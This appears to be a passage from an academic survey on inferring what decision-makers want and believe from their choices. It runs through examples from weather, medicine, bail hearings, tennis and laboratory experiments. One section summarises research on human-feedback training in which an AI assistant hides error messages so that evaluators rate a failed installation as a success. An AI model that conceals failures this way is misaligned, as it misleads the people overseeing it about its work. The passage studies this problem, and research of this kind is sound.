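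The instruction to copy the environment is also ambiguous, because two models of the world can agree about everything that has happened and disagree about what would happen after a change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Its goal is known, and its beliefs about what each treatment does match the facts exactly. In the patients seen so far, treatment 1 gives a good result 60% of the time and treatment 0 does so 40% of the time. The results also depend on blood pressure, and the AI now has to treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level.

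Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that reproduce all the data on treatments, blood pressure and results. Under one, the new patients do well 80% of the time with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0. Under the other, the figures are 40% and 80%. An AI that learned the first model will choose treatment 1 and an AI that learned the second will choose treatment 0, although both have perfectly accurate beliefs about everything that anyone has observed. The data limit the advantage of treatment 1 to between −40 and 80 percentage points, so either treatment could be better. In some other environments, Bellot and colleagues' bounds are tight enough to exclude an action. A simplicity prior would choose between the two models by comparing their lengths, but the AI may not have learned the shorter one.

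## Assuming that the demonstrator's beliefs are correct

An analyst who can't observe a demonstrator's beliefs can assume that they are correct, meaning that the demonstrator's probabilities match the true frequencies given the signals the demonstrator received. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. A demonstrator with correct beliefs may still know very little. For example, someone who never looks at a forecast and gives rain a 50% chance every day has correct beliefs if it rains on half of all days.

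The assumption helps much more if the analyst records the true state along with each action. Caplin (2016) points out in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that standard choice data, which list only what people chose, conflate utilities with perception. Suppose it rains on half of all days and a resident takes an umbrella on half of all days. As before, $c$ is the cost of carrying it and $L$ the cost of a soaking. If the analyst doesn't know which days were rainy, as in the records that Doval and colleagues study, $c$ could be anything between zero and $L$, because the resident may have perfect forecasts and take the umbrella on exactly the rainy days.

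Suppose the analyst also records the weather and finds that the resident takes the umbrella on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry days. The analyst still doesn't know what the resident saw or heard before going out.

### The no-improving-switch test

In 100 days there are 40 rainy days with the umbrella, 10 rainy days without it, 10 dry days with it and 40 dry days without it. So it rains on 80% of the days when the resident takes the umbrella and on 20% of the days when they leave it at home.

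If the resident left the umbrella at home on all 50 of the days when they took it, they would avoid a loss of $50c$ but add a loss of $40L$. If they chose well given correct beliefs, this switch can't make them better off, so $c/L$ is at most 0.8. Taking the umbrella on the other 50 days would add a loss of $50c$ and avoid a loss of $10L$, so $c/L$ is at least 0.2.

In general, let $P(s \mid a)$ be the frequency of state $s$ among the occasions when the demonstrator took action $a$. For every action $a$ that the demonstrator took and every alternative $a'$, the test requires

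$$\sum_s P(s \mid a)\,\bigl[r(s,a) - r(s,a')\bigr] \ge 0.$$

Caplin and Martin (2011), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, call this condition "no improving action switches". They prove that a record is consistent with a maximizer who has correct beliefs exactly when some utility function satisfies all these inequalities, at least one of them strictly. One application of the condition in the journal version (2015) is recovering utility from choices.

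The proof shows why the analyst doesn't need to know the signals. Several different signals may lead the resident to take the umbrella. If taking it is best after each of them, it is also best on average over all of them, and the inequality checks this average. Conversely, if the inequalities hold, the analyst can construct a demonstrator who receives only one signal per action. Here, one signal means an 80% chance of rain and the other a 20% chance. A resident who follows these two signals produces the same record, so the analyst can't tell whether the real resident had only these two or many more.

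Caplin and Martin give examples that translate easily into penalty kicks. Suppose 80% of kicks go right, and a goalkeeper dives right half of the time regardless of where the ball goes. When he dives left, he saves 20% of the shots, and he would have saved 80% by diving right. If he wants to save the ball, he should dive right on those kicks too. If he wants to let it in, he should dive left on the other kicks, where diving right saves 80%. Only a keeper who doesn't care whether he saves the ball would behave this way, and Caplin and Martin exclude him by requiring a strict inequality. So this record fails the test, provided that a save is worth the same on both sides.

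Another keeper passes the test even though he seems to favor one side. Kicks go left and right equally often, and he saves 90% of those that go right but only 30% of those that go left. An analyst who assumed he always knew where the ball was going might conclude that he wanted to let in shots on the left. However, the ball goes right on 56% of his dives to the right and left on 75% of his dives to the left, so switching either kind of dive to the other side would not give him more saves. He may want to save every shot but be bad at spotting the ones that go left.

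### What correct beliefs rule out

If the analyst assumes that the resident's beliefs are correct, the resident's prior chance of rain must equal the recorded 50%, so the analyst can no longer offset a different prior with a different reward. The assumption also rules out the reversed reward, in which the costs of carrying the umbrella and getting soaked become gains of the same size. The two inequalities would then require $c$ to be at least $0.8L$ and at most $0.2L$, which is impossible.

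This holds generally because a demonstrator with correct beliefs earns, on average, at least as much reward as someone who picks actions uniformly at random, and strictly more unless the demonstrator is indifferent between all actions after every signal. This is true of softmax choosers as well as maximizers, since softmax gives better actions higher probabilities. If $R$ and $-R$ both fit the record, the demonstrator must do at least as well as a random chooser under each. But any gain over the random chooser under one is a loss under the other, so the demonstrator must do exactly as well as the random chooser under both, and must therefore be indifferent between all actions after every signal.

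Reversal is therefore impossible whenever the demonstrator's actions track the state closely enough to earn a higher or lower reward than random choice would. A resident who tossed a coin would also carry the umbrella on 50 days in 100, but would get soaked on 25 days instead of 10, so the actual resident must dislike getting soaked. The goalkeeper from the previous section dives the way the kicker's hips point on 95% of kicks. He saves 77% of all kicks, compared with 50% for random dives, so he wants to save the ball if his beliefs are correct.

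A constant reward still fits, because with $c = L = 0$ both inequalities hold as equalities. The analyst has to exclude it by assumption.

The range for $c/L$ also widens as the demonstrator becomes better informed. If the resident took the umbrella on 99% of rainy days and 1% of dry days, the inequalities would allow any ratio between 0.01 and 0.99. Someone who is nearly always sure of the weather makes almost the same choices whether the umbrella is light or heavy. The analyst learns most about the exact ratio from decisions where taking and leaving the umbrella are almost equally good, and a well-informed demonstrator faces few of these.

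### Ignorance or noise?

The test assumes that the resident always takes the best action given what they know. Suppose instead that someone sees the weather perfectly but makes softmax choices with a precision of 1. If $L$ is 2.77 and $c$ is half of that, taking the umbrella in the rain is better by 1.39, the logarithm of 4, so the odds of taking it are 4 to 1. On a dry day, leaving it at home is better by the same amount, so this person also takes the umbrella on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry days.

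So we can't tell from the record whether the resident lacks information or chooses noisily, and mixtures of the two also fit. For example, the resident may get a forecast that is right 90% of the time and follow it on 87.5% of days. The difference matters to someone thinking of improving the forecasts. With perfect forecasts, a resident who had only lacked information would take the umbrella on every rainy day. A resident in the mixed case would take it on about 92% of them, and one who could already see the weather would stay at 80%.

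An analyst who mistakes noise for ignorance may also infer the wrong rewards. Suppose a softmax resident sees the weather, with $L = 1$ and $c = 0.9$. They take the umbrella on 52% of rainy days and 29% of dry days. It rains on 64% of the days when they take it and 40% of the days when they don't, so the test puts $c/L$ between 0.40 and 0.64. The true ratio is 0.9, but the record passes the test, so the analyst has no warning of the error.

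### Signal detection theory

Psychologists often analyze data like these using signal detection theory, which adds an assumption about the form of the signals. In its standard version, the resident forms an overall impression of how threatening the sky looks. Impressions on rainy days and on dry days each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the rainy-day curve is centered higher. The resident takes the umbrella whenever the impression exceeds a cutoff. Taking it on a rainy day is a hit, and taking it on a dry day is a false alarm.

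The analyst can work out the distance between the curves and the position of the cutoff. A hit rate of 80% means that the cutoff is 0.84 standard deviations below the center of the rainy curve, and a false-alarm rate of 20% means that it is 0.84 above the center of the dry curve. The centers are therefore about 1.68 standard deviations apart. This distance, called the sensitivity, measures how well the resident can tell rainy days from dry ones. The cutoff lies halfway between the centers, where the two curves have the same height. An impression at the cutoff is thus equally likely on a rainy and a dry day, so the likelihood ratio there is 1.

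Hits and false alarms together therefore separate the resident's eyesight from their willingness to carry an umbrella. But this willingness still mixes beliefs with wants. If the resident thinks that rain has a prior probability $p$, the best cutoff is where the likelihood ratio equals

$$\frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{c}{L-c}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $c/L = 0.5$, this is 1. With $p = 0.8$ and $c/L = 0.8$, it is $\tfrac14 \times 4$, which is also 1. A resident who thinks rain is common but finds the umbrella a nuisance has the same sensitivity and cutoff as one who thinks rain is less common and minds the umbrella less. Any pair in which $c/L$ equals $p$ fits this record.

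If the resident's beliefs are assumed to be correct, $p$ must be 0.5, so $c/L$ must also be 0.5. For the same record, the switch test gave only a range from 0.2 to 0.8. The result is more precise here because the analyst can use the bell curves to work out how likely rain was on days when the resident was just barely willing to take the umbrella. The switch test uses only the average chance of rain over all the days when they took it. The exact answer may be wrong if the impressions don't follow bell curves, or if some of the errors come from noise in the choice itself.

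### Paying for attention

In these examples the demonstrator's signals were given, but people can also decide how carefully to look. Checking three forecasts takes time, and someone who doesn't mind a little rain may reasonably decide not to. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) characterizes exactly which patterns of apparent mistakes are consistent with choosing information optimally when getting it takes time, effort or money. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) presents the resulting test as a method of inverse reinforcement learning for an analyst who sees the state and the action but not the signal.

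Part of the test is the no-improving-switch condition. The other part compares the demonstrator's behavior in environments with different rewards. Suppose that on ordinary days $L$ is 10 and $c$ is 5, and the resident takes the umbrella on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. On days when they have to look smart, $L$ is 20 and $c$ is 10, and the figures are 90% and 10%. These are the resident's total losses over 100 days of each kind, with the attention they actually paid and with the two levels of attention swapped:

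| | Ordinary days | Smart days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual attention | 350 | 600 | 950 |
| Attention swapped | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Swapping would make the resident worse off. The analyst can conclude this without knowing the cost of attention, because the resident uses the same two levels of attention either way. If the resident had looked more carefully on ordinary days than on smart ones, swapping would have saved 50, and no cost of attention could have explained the behavior. With more than two environments, the analyst also has to check longer cycles of swaps, which is why the condition is called "no improving attention cycles".

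The same figures also bound the cost of attention. On ordinary days, the resident passed up extra care that would have saved 50. On smart days, they took extra care that saved 100. So the extra care costs between 50 and 100 per 100 days.

Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) derive a stricter test for models in which people have a fixed capacity to perceive things and can use it freely. This resident would fail the test, because they showed on smart days that they could attend more carefully, and doing so on ordinary days too would have saved them 50.

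Krishnamurthy's version requires the prior and the cost of attention to be the same in every environment. It yields a set of rewards and costs that all explain the record equally well, and with only one environment, any cost of attention fits. As written, his inequalities always have a solution, because zero reward everywhere and equal attention costs satisfy them. The analyst has to rule out this solution separately, as with the switch test.

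Most applied work makes a more specific assumption about the cost. It assumes that demonstrators pay an amount $\lambda$ for each unit of information, measured by how much the signal reduces their uncertainty on average. The economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed that the best strategy then has the form

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{P(a)\,\exp\{r(s,a)/\lambda\}}{\sum_{a'} P(a')\,\exp\{r(s,a')/\lambda\}},$$

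where $P(a)$ is the overall probability with which the demonstrator expects to take action $a$. If all actions are equally likely overall, this is the softmax formula with a precision of $1/\lambda$. So yet another resident fits the original record, one who could see the weather perfectly but finds it too much trouble.

Residents with this record may behave differently in another climate. The next table shows how four of them, all with correct beliefs and $c/L = 0.5$, behave in a town where it rains on 70% of days. Each cell gives the share of rainy days on which the resident takes the umbrella, followed by the share of dry days.

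| How the resident decides | Rain on 50% of days | Rain on 70% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the weather, makes softmax choices | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% |
| Follows one of two signals | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% |
| Uses the best cutoff for how threatening the sky looks | 80%, 20% | 91%, 37% |
| Pays for attention | 80%, 20% | 95%, 56% |

If it rained on 80% of days or more, the last resident would stop looking and always take the umbrella.

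*Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models* (Kristensen and Zhu, 2026) examines how much an analyst can learn from this model when the demonstrator's prior may be wrong. The paper divides each option's payoff into a part the demonstrator already knows, such as the option's price, and a part the demonstrator has to find out. In the umbrella example, $c$ is known and $L$ matters only if it rains.

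The part of the payoffs that the demonstrator has to find out is the easier one to identify. In the dry town, the last resident's odds of taking the umbrella are 4 to 1 in the rain and 1 to 4 otherwise, so rain multiplies the odds by 16. In the wet town, the odds are 20 to 1 and 5 to 4, and rain again multiplies them by 16. The prior affects the odds only through the factor $P(a)$, which cancels out of this comparison, so the logarithm of 16 is $L/\lambda$ whatever the resident believes about the climate. Kristensen and Zhu prove more generally, for choices among at least three options, that the uncertain part of the payoffs and the cost of information are identified up to a choice of zero and unit, even if the prior is unknown and wrong. Their result assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics don't differ in other ways.

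The known part is harder to identify because people take it into account before they decide how closely to look, so it also affects $P(a)$. The analyst must already know either the prior or much of the form of this part of the payoff. With enough restrictions on that form, the analyst can recover the prior too. But if people also differ in unrecorded ways, Kristensen and Zhu can show that the known part is identified only if the prior is close to the truth.

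If an analyst assumes that the demonstrator's beliefs are correct, a wrong prior can lead the analyst to infer the wrong reward. Suppose a resident of the dry town, for whom attention takes effort, has $c/L = 0.5$ but mistakenly thinks it rains on 70% of days. They take the umbrella on 95% of rainy days and 56% of dry ones. An analyst who assumes correct beliefs can fit these numbers perfectly, but infers that $c/L$ is 0.32, mistaking the resident's pessimism about the weather for a greater tolerance for carrying umbrellas.

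All of these results require the analyst to know which recorded facts the demonstrator already knew and which they still had to find out. Kristensen and Zhu call this a strong assumption and leave open how to do without it. An analyst who doesn't know what the demonstrator saw may find this the hardest requirement to meet.

### Radiologists and judges

Some radiologists diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays much more often than others who see similar patients. They may worry more about missing a case, or they may be worse at reading the images. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) separates these explanations using records from the US Veterans Health Administration. Patients there are assigned to radiologists almost at random, so about the same share of each radiologist's patients should have pneumonia. Doctors diagnose some of the missed cases when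 the patients return.

If radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in their cutoffs, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia. One radiologist catches 90% of these cases and wrongly diagnoses 5% of the other patients, so she diagnoses 13.5% of all patients. A colleague catches 80% and wrongly diagnoses 10% of the others, so he diagnoses 17%. He diagnoses more patients but also misses more cases. A lower cutoff can't explain this, because it would increase correct diagnoses as well as wrong ones.

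The real records show the same pattern. Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also tended to miss more cases, and Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimate that differences in skill can explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses. In their model, radiologists regard a missed case as worse than a false alarm, so less skilled radiologists choose lower cutoffs.

The conclusion about radiologists' skill depends less on their beliefs being correct than the conclusion about their preferences does. A radiologist who overestimates how common pneumonia is will diagnose it as readily as one who is especially afraid of missing it. Radiologists who are randomly assigned similar patients can still hold different beliefs about them. However, a mistake about how common the disease is only moves a radiologist's cutoff for diagnosing it, so it can't by itself make someone both diagnose more patients and miss more cases.

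Rambachan's study of New York bail judges (2024) restricts what the judges may want and tests their predictions, instead of assuming that those predictions are correct. It also has to allow for things that judges see but datasets don't record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, give expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. Such information may give a judge a good reason to detain someone with a clean record.

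The switch test doesn't require knowing what the judge observed. Suppose a judge releases defendants whose risk of failing to appear is below some threshold and detains the rest. If the judge's beliefs are correct, then whatever the judge saw in court, the defendants released from any group must fail to appear at a rate no higher than the threshold, and those detained would have failed to appear at a rate no lower. So if the judge applies the same threshold to two groups, the defendants released from one can't be riskier on average than those detained from the other.

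Near-random assignment of defendants to judges limits how high the detained defendants' rate of failing to appear could be. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of a group and 20% of those released fail to appear, which is 18% of the group. Even if all the detained defendants would have failed too, the rate for the whole group is at most 28%. A strict judge with similar defendants releases 60%, of whom 15% fail to appear, or 9% of the group. That leaves at most 19% of the group who were detained by the strict judge and would have failed to appear. Since this judge detained 40% of the group, at most 47.5% of those detained would have failed. If the strict judge also releases defendants from another group and more than half of them fail to appear, correct beliefs and a single threshold can't explain these decisions, whatever private information the judge had.

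Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes therefore allows for what they may have seen in court. It still depends on the assumption of a single threshold.

### Are beliefs correct in practice?

According to Caplin and Martin, rational expectations are easiest to justify as the result of trial and error in a familiar environment. This justification works well for people deciding whether to carry an umbrella, since they find out every day whether they needed one. It is weaker for judges, who never learn whether a defendant they detained would have come back to court.

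In Caplin and Martin's experiment, people made many mistakes in every version of the task, but their choices always satisfied the inequalities, so ignorance can explain many mistakes without false beliefs. But a demonstrator can pass the test while holding false beliefs, because the test detects an error only when no permitted reward could explain the behavior. The resident who thinks it rains on 70% of days passes, since some value of $c/L$ would justify their choices if their beliefs were correct.

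Rambachan's results on judges are evidence that even professionals sometimes have wrong beliefs, and researchers have also estimated biased beliefs for tennis players and firms. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also cites 2018 work by Jon Kleinberg and coauthors on bail in New York, in which simple machine learning models predicted failures to appear better than judges did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find the wider evidence on such comparisons mixed. Experiments give people and algorithms the same task but leave out much of the information a judge would see. Studies of real decisions include that information, but researchers then have to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

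They also distinguish useful information that only the judge sees from noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanor. A judge who treats demeanor as informative when it isn't has false beliefs. But if the record doesn't include demeanor, the analyst may wrongly conclude from the decisions that the judge has useful private information.

Manchanda and colleagues show how common private information can be. They studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, and looked for decisions that no simple, accurate model of the magistrate could reproduce. These made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases. In a sample whose hearing records the researchers read, every case involved a recording error, charges from outside the county, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but the dataset lacked. An analyst with only the dataset might have called these decisions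 mistakes. The study compares magistrates' decisions with their own usual practice, not with how defendants later behaved, so it doesn't establish whether the magistrates' predictions were right.

Two of the magistrates also disagreed with each other in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. If both had correct beliefs and the same information, they would agree about the risks, so the disagreement would have to come from what they wanted. If we don't assume their beliefs are correct, one of them may instead be wrong about young defendants.

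## Fixing part of the reward or part of the beliefs

Assuming that the demonstrator's beliefs are correct fixes all of them at once. An analyst who doubts that assumption may still know something narrower. The demonstrator's goal may be obvious, the analyst may know what the demonstrator believed, or something may have changed the demonstrator's information without changing what they wanted. These premises fix one part of the explanation so that behavior can reveal the rest, and they can fail in different ways.

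### A known goal

Professional tennis players presumably want to win. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) use this premise to infer what servers believe. A server can aim at the receiver's left, right or body. A serve in each direction has some chance of landing in, and some chance of winning the rally if it does. They estimate these chances from point-by-point match records. They also work out which beliefs about the chances would make the server's actual choices sensible, and compare those beliefs with the estimates.

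The servers could apparently do much better. If Rafael Nadal served in the best direction at every score and Novak Djokovic didn't adapt, Nadal would win 91.5% of his service games against Djokovic instead of 71%. Part of this gain comes from the scoring system, which magnifies small advantages. Increasing a server's share of points from 50% to 55% increases his share of service games from 50% to 62%. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players choose badly mainly because they have wrong beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, not because they are bad at optimizing.

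Knowing the reward would not be enough to reach this conclusion. Suppose a server who chooses by softmax gets a reward of 1 for winning a point, and serves left 60% of the time and right 40%. The log-odds of serving left are 0.41, so with a precision of 10, the server must think that serving left raises the chance of winning by about 4 percentage points. But the server could believe the chances are 64% for left and 60% for right, or 54% and 50%, and with a precision of 5 the difference would be about 8 points. In the earlier example with ten states and four actions, an analyst who knew every reward and the discount factor would still have to infer 360 believed probabilities from 30 choice frequencies.

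Rawat and Rust therefore attribute the identification of the tennis beliefs to two premises, that the reward is known and that the beliefs take a restricted form. Anderson and colleagues distinguish 324 situations by the score and the directions of the last two first serves. Without any restriction, they would need 4,536 numbers to describe one server's choices and chances against one opponent. Their preferred model uses 44. The beliefs inferred for a server at one score therefore depend partly on what the server did at other scores.

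"Winning" also needs a definition. Anderson and colleagues fit models of servers who try to win the game, the current point, or just the current serve. The current-serve model usually fails because players serve differently when they have a second serve in reserve. They nearly always reject the game model too, because it requires beliefs that are too pessimistic compared with actual results. The point model usually fits best. This is a sensible way to choose between goals, but it assumes that players' beliefs are not too far from the truth, which is a weak version of the assumption that knowing the goal was supposed to make unnecessary.

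Researchers also dispute whether servers make these mistakes at all. If servers choose directions as game theory predicts, they should win equally often with each direction. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates match this prediction very closely. Anderson and colleagues argue that their tests are more sensitive because they include serves at the body, allow for the effect of previous serves, and follow the whole game instead of treating each point separately.

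Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, instead fixes the beliefs, assuming that players know their chances and optimize perfectly. Dupuy then infers what they want from how much risk they take with a serve. A risky serve lands in less often but is harder to return. Many professionals serve more cautiously than they would if they only wanted to win as many points as possible. An earlier study by Klaassen and Magnus treated such departures as small inefficiencies, but Dupuy attributes them to a taste for rallies.

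Let $x$ be the probability that a serve lands in. If it does, the server wins the point outright with probability $f(x)$ and wins it through a rally with probability $k(x)$. A point won outright is worth 1 and a point won through a rally is worth $w$, so the expected worth of the serve is

$$x\,\bigl[f(x) + w\,k(x)\bigr].$$

Dupuy estimates that $w$ is above 1 for 119 of 151 players, and significantly so for 76 of them. Without this taste, players would increase their chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points, which would add about $33,000 to their expected prize money at the US Open.

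But $w$ and $k(x)$ enter the formula only as a product. A server with $w = 1.1$ serves exactly like one who cares only about winning points but overestimates by a tenth how often they will win through a rally, expecting 44%, say, instead of the true 40%. This holds on first and second serves and at every level of risk, as long as the inflated probabilities don't exceed 1, so no record of serves can distinguish the two servers. Dupuy has other reasons to believe in the taste. Players often talk about enjoying themselves on court, and top players spend about 90% of their practice on rallies although servers win about 45% of their points with unreturned serves. The remarks about enjoyment are some evidence for a taste, but the practice figure is weaker evidence, since players who overestimate their chances in rallies might practice them just as much.

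### A formula for beliefs

In a laboratory, the researcher can set the prior and the evidence, and then only has to find out how people combine them. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes experiments in which students saw six balls drawn from one of two bingo cages and guessed which cage it was. In one version, two thirds of the balls in cage A and half of those in cage B carried a particular mark. The students knew these proportions and the prior chance of cage A, which was one third, one half or two thirds.

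Mu and colleagues assume that a student's belief $b$ in cage A follows the formula

$$\log\frac{b}{1-b} = a_0 + a_1 \log\frac{P(\text{balls}\mid A)}{P(\text{balls}\mid B)} + a_2 \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

Bayes' rule is the case $a_0 = 0$ and $a_1 = a_2 = 1$. Someone whose $a_1$ is larger than their $a_2$ gives the balls too much weight compared with the prior, which psychologists call the representativeness heuristic. The formula has three unknown numbers instead of a separate unknown belief for every possible draw.

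Even so, the choices of an exact optimizer don't reveal all three, because it picks cage A whenever $b$ is above one half. If $a_0$ is zero, doubling $a_1$ and $a_2$ makes every belief more extreme but moves none of them across one half. A student who is far too confident and one who is far too hesitant can therefore both make exactly the same choices as a student who follows Bayes' rule.

Noisy choices reveal how strong a belief is, because a softmax chooser makes more mistakes when the two cages seem about equally likely. Mu and colleagues prove that noisy choices identify the whole formula and the amount of noise, if the experiment includes priors arbitrarily close to 0 and 1. The proof requires the reward for a correct answer to be fixed as the unit. Otherwise, we couldn't tell whether a student who guesses wildly is careless or just doesn't care about the prize.

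In practice the identification is fragile. Mu and colleagues compare two students with $a_0 = 0$. One has $a_1 = a_2 = 0.8$ and a precision of 5, and the other has $a_1 = a_2 = 0.008$ and a precision of 500. These are the beliefs and choices that follow from the formula:

| Odds for cage A under Bayes' rule | Belief in A, precision 5 | Chooses A | Belief in A, precision 500 | Chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
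| 2 to 1 | 64% | 79% | 50.1% | 80% |
| 20 to 1 | 92% | 98.5% | 50.6% | 99.8% |

One student learns a lot from the balls and the other almost nothing, but their choices differ noticeably only when the answer is nearly certain. Each student in the California experiments made at most 20 choices, far too few to detect a difference of one percentage point.

The bias an analyst finds also depends on where they assume the noise comes from. For 221 of the California students, Mu and colleagues estimate $a_1 = 2.38$ and $a_2 = 1.86$ if the errors occur in the choice, which would mean the students gave too much weight to the balls. If the errors occur while the students work out their beliefs, the estimates are 1.05 and 0.97, close to the equal weights Bayes' rule requires. The model with errors in the choice fits much better, which is a good reason to prefer it.

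A formula can also omit something that matters. This one depends only on how many marked balls appeared, not on their order. Mu and colleagues also reanalyze an experiment in which its designers worried that people give recent observations too much weight, so they showed all the balls at once.

### Beliefs carried over from one task to another

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) have a person perform tasks with known rewards, infer how the person thinks the controls work, and then use those beliefs to infer what the person wants in a new task. For example, a remote operator who keeps steering a robot past a doorway may want it to go somewhere else, or may underestimate how far it slides. If the operator also overshot a marked target in practice, they are more likely to be underestimating the slide.

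One practice task isn't enough to identify a person's beliefs. If the goal is to reach a flag, any movement makes sense for someone who thinks that every movement leads there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, so that the same beliefs have to explain why the person moved differently when the flag was somewhere else. They can also assume that the person expects only movements that are possible, but may be wrong about which control produces which movement. In their simulations, both measures made the inferred beliefs more accurate. A standard method learned the wrong rewards from misguided demonstrators when it assumed their beliefs were correct, but learned accurate rewards when it used the inferred beliefs.

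Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. The players' inferred beliefs about the game's physics explained their actions better than the real physics did. Software could then help by working out where each player expected an action to take the craft and choosing the action that would take it there.

This method assumes that beliefs stay the same from task to task, which is reasonable for people who have practiced with a system and still find it awkward. But if the operator learns about the slide between the practice tasks and the new one, the analyst will correct for a mistake the operator no longer makes and infer the wrong destination. Reddy and colleagues write that their method could in principle work without known rewards in the practice tasks, but that the beliefs are then usually too hard to learn.

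### Known beliefs

The analyst may instead know what the demonstrator believed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this case for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI systems in which people compare pairs of results and the system learns a reward from their preferences. The demonstrator is the person making the comparisons, who often sees only part of what the system did and has to judge each result by its expected worth.

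Suppose a software assistant tries to install a program, and the evaluator sees only a log. A clean log can mean that the installation worked, or that it failed and the assistant hid the error message. The evaluator gives these a 75% and a 25% chance. A working installation is worth 8 to the evaluator and a hidden failure is worth −8, so a clean log has an expected worth of

$$0.75 \times 8 + 0.25 \times (-8) = 4.$$

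A softmax evaluator with a precision of 1 prefers the clean log 98% of the time over one that openly reports that the assistant did nothing, which is worth 0. The analyst knows the 75% and 25% probabilities and can work back from 98% to an expected worth of 4. But this gives only one equation for two unknowns, so the worths could also be 4 and 4, or 0 and 16. In the last case, the evaluator would want the assistant to fail and hide it.

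All these solutions differ by multiples of the same change, which raises the worth of a working installation by 1 and lowers that of a hidden failure by 3. This doesn't affect the expected worth, because $0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 3 = 0$. If we write the evaluator's beliefs as a matrix, with a row for each thing they might see and a column for each thing that might have happened, the changes that leave every expected worth the same form the matrix's null space. We can't distinguish rewards that differ by a change in the null space, however many comparisons the evaluator makes.

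The set of possible rewards shrinks when the evaluator holds different beliefs about the same two outcomes. Suppose some logs include a vague warning, after which the evaluator gives a working installation only a 25% chance. Those logs have an expected worth of $0.25 \times 8 - 0.75 \times 8 = -4$. The two equations then have only one solution, 8 for a working installation and −8 for one that doesn't work. Recovering the ferry commuter's preferences likewise required choices made under different beliefs.

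For systems that act over several steps, the ambiguity can be smaller than the null space. An evaluator then judges a whole sequence of states, whose worth is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way. Lang and colleagues prove that the evaluator's comparisons determine the worth of every sequence, except for an added constant and any changes in the null space that some reward function could produce. In one of their examples, a log is silent either because the assistant installed a software library without problems or because it never tried. The null space contains a change in this example, but no reward function could produce it, so the comparisons determine the worth of every sequence up to an added constant.

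In another of their examples, a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages beforehand. The evaluator's comparisons therefore reveal only the average value of these two kinds of success. They are compatible with a very large reward for succeeding with the messages suppressed. A system trained on that reward would suppress them every time, even though the analyst had described the evaluator's beliefs correctly.

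Ignoring the evaluator's beliefs is usually worse. The standard method treats the evaluator as if they saw everything, so it learns how good results look instead of how good they are. Lang and colleagues study systems that are optimal by this measure but not by the evaluator's true reward, in settings where each state always produces the same observation. They prove that, compared with a truly optimal system, such a system either looks better while making the evaluator overestimate its results more, or sacrifices real value so that the evaluator underestimates them less, or both. In four simulated tests, the standard method never found the best policy, while a method that used the evaluator's beliefs found it three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because the comparisons left the reward ambiguous in that test too.

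An analyst will rarely know the beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred worths. How small the error in the beliefs has to be depends on how much the beliefs vary. In the example with warnings, an analyst who assumes 74% and 26% instead of 75% and 25% concludes that a working installation is worth 8.3 instead of 8. If the warning were so vague that the evaluator's beliefs were 52% without it and 48% with it, an analyst who assumed 51% and 49% would conclude that a working installation was worth 16 instead of 8.

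A more basic difficulty is that people have different beliefs, and nobody has a probability for every possible state of a complicated computer system. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling evaluators' expectations about only the few features that matter to them. This would make the matrix smaller, but the analyst would have to know in advance which features matter.

### A variable that moves only one of the two

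An analyst who knows neither the reward nor the beliefs may still know of something that affects only one of them. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction. Rambachan assumed, for example, that certain characteristics of defendants affect what judges predict but not what they want.

When firms compete, each firm's profit depends on what its rivals do, and the firm has to guess what that will be. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) surveys models of such competition. The standard model assumes that every firm has correct beliefs about its rivals and responds optimally to what they actually do. The survey also covers models in which firms have biased beliefs.

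Suppose a restaurant chain is deciding whether to open in a town where a rival may open too. Opening is worth 2 if the rival stays out and −2 if the rival comes, and not opening is worth 0. If the chain thinks the rival will come with probability $q$, opening has an expected value of $2 - 4q$. The chain makes softmax choices with a precision of 1. The rival opens more often in towns close to its existing restaurants, because they are cheaper for it to supply. The distance to those restaurants therefore affects whether the chain expects the rival to come, but not the chain's profit once the rival has opened or stayed out.

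| Distance to the rival's restaurants | Rival opens | Chain's belief that the rival will open | Chain opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 80% | 80% | 23% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Far | 20% | 40% | 60% |

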